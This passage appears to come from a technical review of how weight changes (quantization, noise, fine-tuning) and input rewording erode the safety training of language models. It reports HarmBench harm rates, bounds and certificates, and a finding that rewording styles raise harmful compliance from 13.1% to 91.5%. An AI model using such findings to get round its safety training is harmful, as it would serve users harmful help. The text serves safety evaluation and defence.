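The inference has several gaps. The formula requires a slope of exactly zero, which training rarely reaches. If the loss may rise by at most 0.5 and the curvature is 6.25, the formula gives a radius of 0.4, but a slope of 1 would reduce that to 0.27. The formula also uses the curvature at a single point, but the curvature can increase within the radius, as the Jacobian can. The curvature was measured only for the selected neurons, while rounding changes all the weights. Finally, the loss compares the probabilities of given pairs of responses, so keeping it below a threshold doesn't rule out an unsafe answer to a particular prompt.

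Lower curvature may not mean that the model's outputs are less sensitive to its weights. The DPO loss is −ln σ(m), where σ is the sigmoid function and m measures how much more strongly the model favours the safe response than it did before training. The loss's curvature with respect to m is 0.25 at m = 0 and about 0.045 at m = 3, so a stronger preference can flatten the loss even if the outputs are just as sensitive to the weights. Yang and colleagues report that ShaPO produced the largest preference margins during training, so stronger preferences, though useful, may explain its lower curvature.

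### Measured losses of safety

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, perturbed the weights of a safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They then gave it harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and scored its answers with HarmBench's own classifier, with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether each answer opened with a standard refusal.

| Weight change | Perplexity | Harmful, HarmBench classifier | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 | No standard refusal |
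|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 4-bit rounding | 9.0 | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
| Random noise, level 1 | 10.4 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Random noise, level 2 | 20.8 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits roughly doubled the rate of harmful answers on the first two measures but raised the average loss on ordinary text by only 0.09. Level 1 noise raised it by 0.23 but did less harm to safety than rounding did on all three measures. So judging safety by a tight bound on the average loss would have been misleading about which model was safer.

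Level 2 noise raised the loss by 0.92, but the HarmBench classifier found fewer harmful answers than after rounding. The other two measures ranked the models in the opposite order, possibly because a badly damaged model writes confused text that contains no standard refusal but gives little useful help.

Rounding the activations to 4 bits as well raised the three rates to between 26% and 41%. That result is weaker evidence about the effect of weight changes, because rounding the activations adds new errors at every layer.

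Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that estimates how to update the model by comparing its loss at randomly perturbed weights. This tends to lower the average loss around the current weights instead of the loss at a single point. Their theorem shows that one such update reduces the expected damage from random noise if the loss and its gradient are both Lipschitz. The paper requires both conditions to hold for all weight settings, but they fail for networks with more than one layer. A local version might hold, but it would need its own constants.

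In the experiments, most of the added robustness came from ordinary safety training. After 100 steps of it, the share of the 4-bit model's answers classified as harmful by the HarmBench classifier fell from 21.0% to 9.0%. Applying the remedy afterwards left that rate unchanged and lowered the other two rates by 1.0 and 3.7 percentage points. Ordinary safety training does not penalize sensitivity to weight changes. It may have worked by making the model's refusals more decisive, so that a perturbation would have a larger margin to overcome.

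### When the constant is unknown

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, are unusually explicit about what a Lipschitz bound can support. They tried to restore safe behaviour in VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model. At each step, their method tests 30 randomly perturbed copies of the model and moves the weights toward the copies that behave better. A penalty on distance from the starting weights, called an anchor, pulls the weights back toward them.

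If the rate of unsafe answers is Lipschitz in the weights, the anchor limits how far that rate can rise. This seems to explain why the anchor would help, although Latif and colleagues say they estimated neither the Lipschitz constant nor the step-size limit that the argument needs. They also note that the bound limits improvement as much as deterioration, and call it a statement about "staying close to the starting model, not a safety certificate".

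In Latif and colleagues' experiment, the unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 13.8% without the anchor and to 9.9% with it. At the checkpoint they used, the anchor tightens the theoretical limit on how far the model can move by about 30%. If distance determined the size of the effect, the anchored model's unsafe rate should have changed less, but it changed more than three times as much. This is consistent with the bound, because a shorter move in a better direction can reduce the unsafe rate more. The researchers couldn't measure how far either model actually moved, and they trained each version only once.

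The bound also depends on how the model picks tokens. When it samples each token at random, a small weight change shifts the probabilities slightly, so the expected unsafe rate changes smoothly. With *greedy decoding*, which always takes the highest-scoring token, the output jumps whenever another token's logit overtakes the highest one, so the unsafe rate has no finite Lipschitz constant.

Latif and colleagues ran the same models twice with greedy decoding, and at most one response in a hundred was identical across the two runs. The likely cause is small differences in rounding, which arise when the hardware adds numbers in a different order. A model trained with a common reinforcement-learning method was 3 percentage points less safe than the original model in one run and 5.5 points safer in the other, even though its weights were the same in both.

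A bound based on outputs avoids the unknown constant. The *KL divergence* measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If its average between the two models' responses is at most 0.02, their unsafe rates can't differ by more than √(0.02/2), or 10 percentage points. Developers can estimate the divergence by sampling responses, but they have to sample under the conditions in which the model will be used. Latif and colleagues' reinforcement-learning run tracked the divergence while the model had a safety prompt, so the logged values don't bound how much its behavior changes without one.

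Another way to deal with an unknown constant is to state the missing condition as part of the theorem. *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this. Its main guarantee covers the average behaviour of a model with random noise in its trainable weights. The guarantee extends to the model people actually use only if the noise rarely moves any logit by more than half of a chosen buffer γ, on any input. An upper bound on L_θ could establish this. Training instead penalises changes in the model's predictions under noise, which encourages stability on the training examples but doesn't prove it for all inputs. A larger γ makes the condition easier to meet, but it also increases the factor 1 + e^γ that multiplies the error bound, which is about 8.4 for γ = 2.

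Even a proven bound guarantees only stability, not safety. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Position* about certificates for input changes. A certified answer may already be wrong, and an input that an attacker has altered can also be certified. Their extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to everything, which would be certified on every input but useless. Certificates for weight changes have the same weakness, because if someone has already tampered with the model, the certificate covers the tampered behaviour.

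### From weight changes to input changes

Users can't normally change a model's weights, but they can choose its input, so it would be valuable if robustness to one implied robustness to the other. Chen and colleagues argue that the two are linked through the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. Write W for the embedding matrix and x for a token, represented as a list with a single 1 in it. Changing the weights by ΔW adds ΔW · x to the token's vector. If W can produce every possible vector, as they say is true of current language models, then some input change Δx satisfies

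**W · Δx = ΔW · x**

The later layers receive the same vector in both cases, so they respond identically. If a change to the embedding weights breaks the model's safety, some change to the input does too. Chen and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why language models are vulnerable to both harmful fine-tuning and *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around safety training.

The argument covers only the embedding weights, and the most damaging weight change may be in another layer. The matching Δx can mix many tokens in fractional and even negative amounts, so it usually doesn't correspond to anything a user could type, which has to be made of whole tokens. Δx can also be much larger than the weight change if W shrinks vectors in the direction needed.

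A similar calculation works in the other direction. For any input change Δx, Evans and Tanner's formula for the smallest change to one layer gives a first-layer weight change that has the same effect and a size of at most ‖W‖₂ · ‖Δx‖/‖x‖. So if no first-layer weight change up to size r can flip a prediction, no input change up to size r · ‖x‖/‖W‖₂ can flip it. In the toy network, the safe first-layer change of 1.41 gives a safe input change of 1.41 × 1.41/4 = 0.5. The product of the layers' norms gives the same safe size directly.

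Worst-case robustness to weight changes therefore implies some robustness to input changes, but for language models the amount is likely to be tiny. Replacing one token with another moves its vector by the distance between the two embeddings. If that distance is 0.5, the weight guarantee has to cover changes of at least 0.5. Chen and colleagues' simpler guarantee for the averaged score covers changes only up to about 0.025 when the noise level is 0.01, and a jailbreak can change many tokens at once. Robustness to random noise implies even less, because the calculation only works if every direction is safe.

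Training experiments suggest a modest practical link between robustness to weight changes and robustness to altered images. Tsai and colleagues describe adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method that first finds a harmful change to each training image and then a harmful change to the weights. Adding the second step made robustness to altered images carry over better to new images. But the method always trains on altered images too, so it doesn't show that perturbing the weights is enough to produce that robustness.

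ShaPO offers a cleaner comparison because it perturbs the weights without using adversarial prompts. When Yang and colleagues added it to plain DPO, the average rate of unsafe answers on four unfamiliar benchmarks fell from 28.8% to 26.3% according to one automated judge and from 16.9% to 14.1% according to another. Perturbing all the weights helped slightly less, and perturbing randomly chosen neurons made almost no difference.

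Changes to the input can have far larger effects than these. Latif and colleagues found that switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-1.7B raised its rate of unsafe final answers from 31.7% to 40.8%. Another small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, complied with 13.1% of harmful requests in their original wording and with 91.5% under the most effective of 20 rewording styles. The weights did not change in either case, so even a perfect bound on the effect of weight changes would not have predicted these increases.
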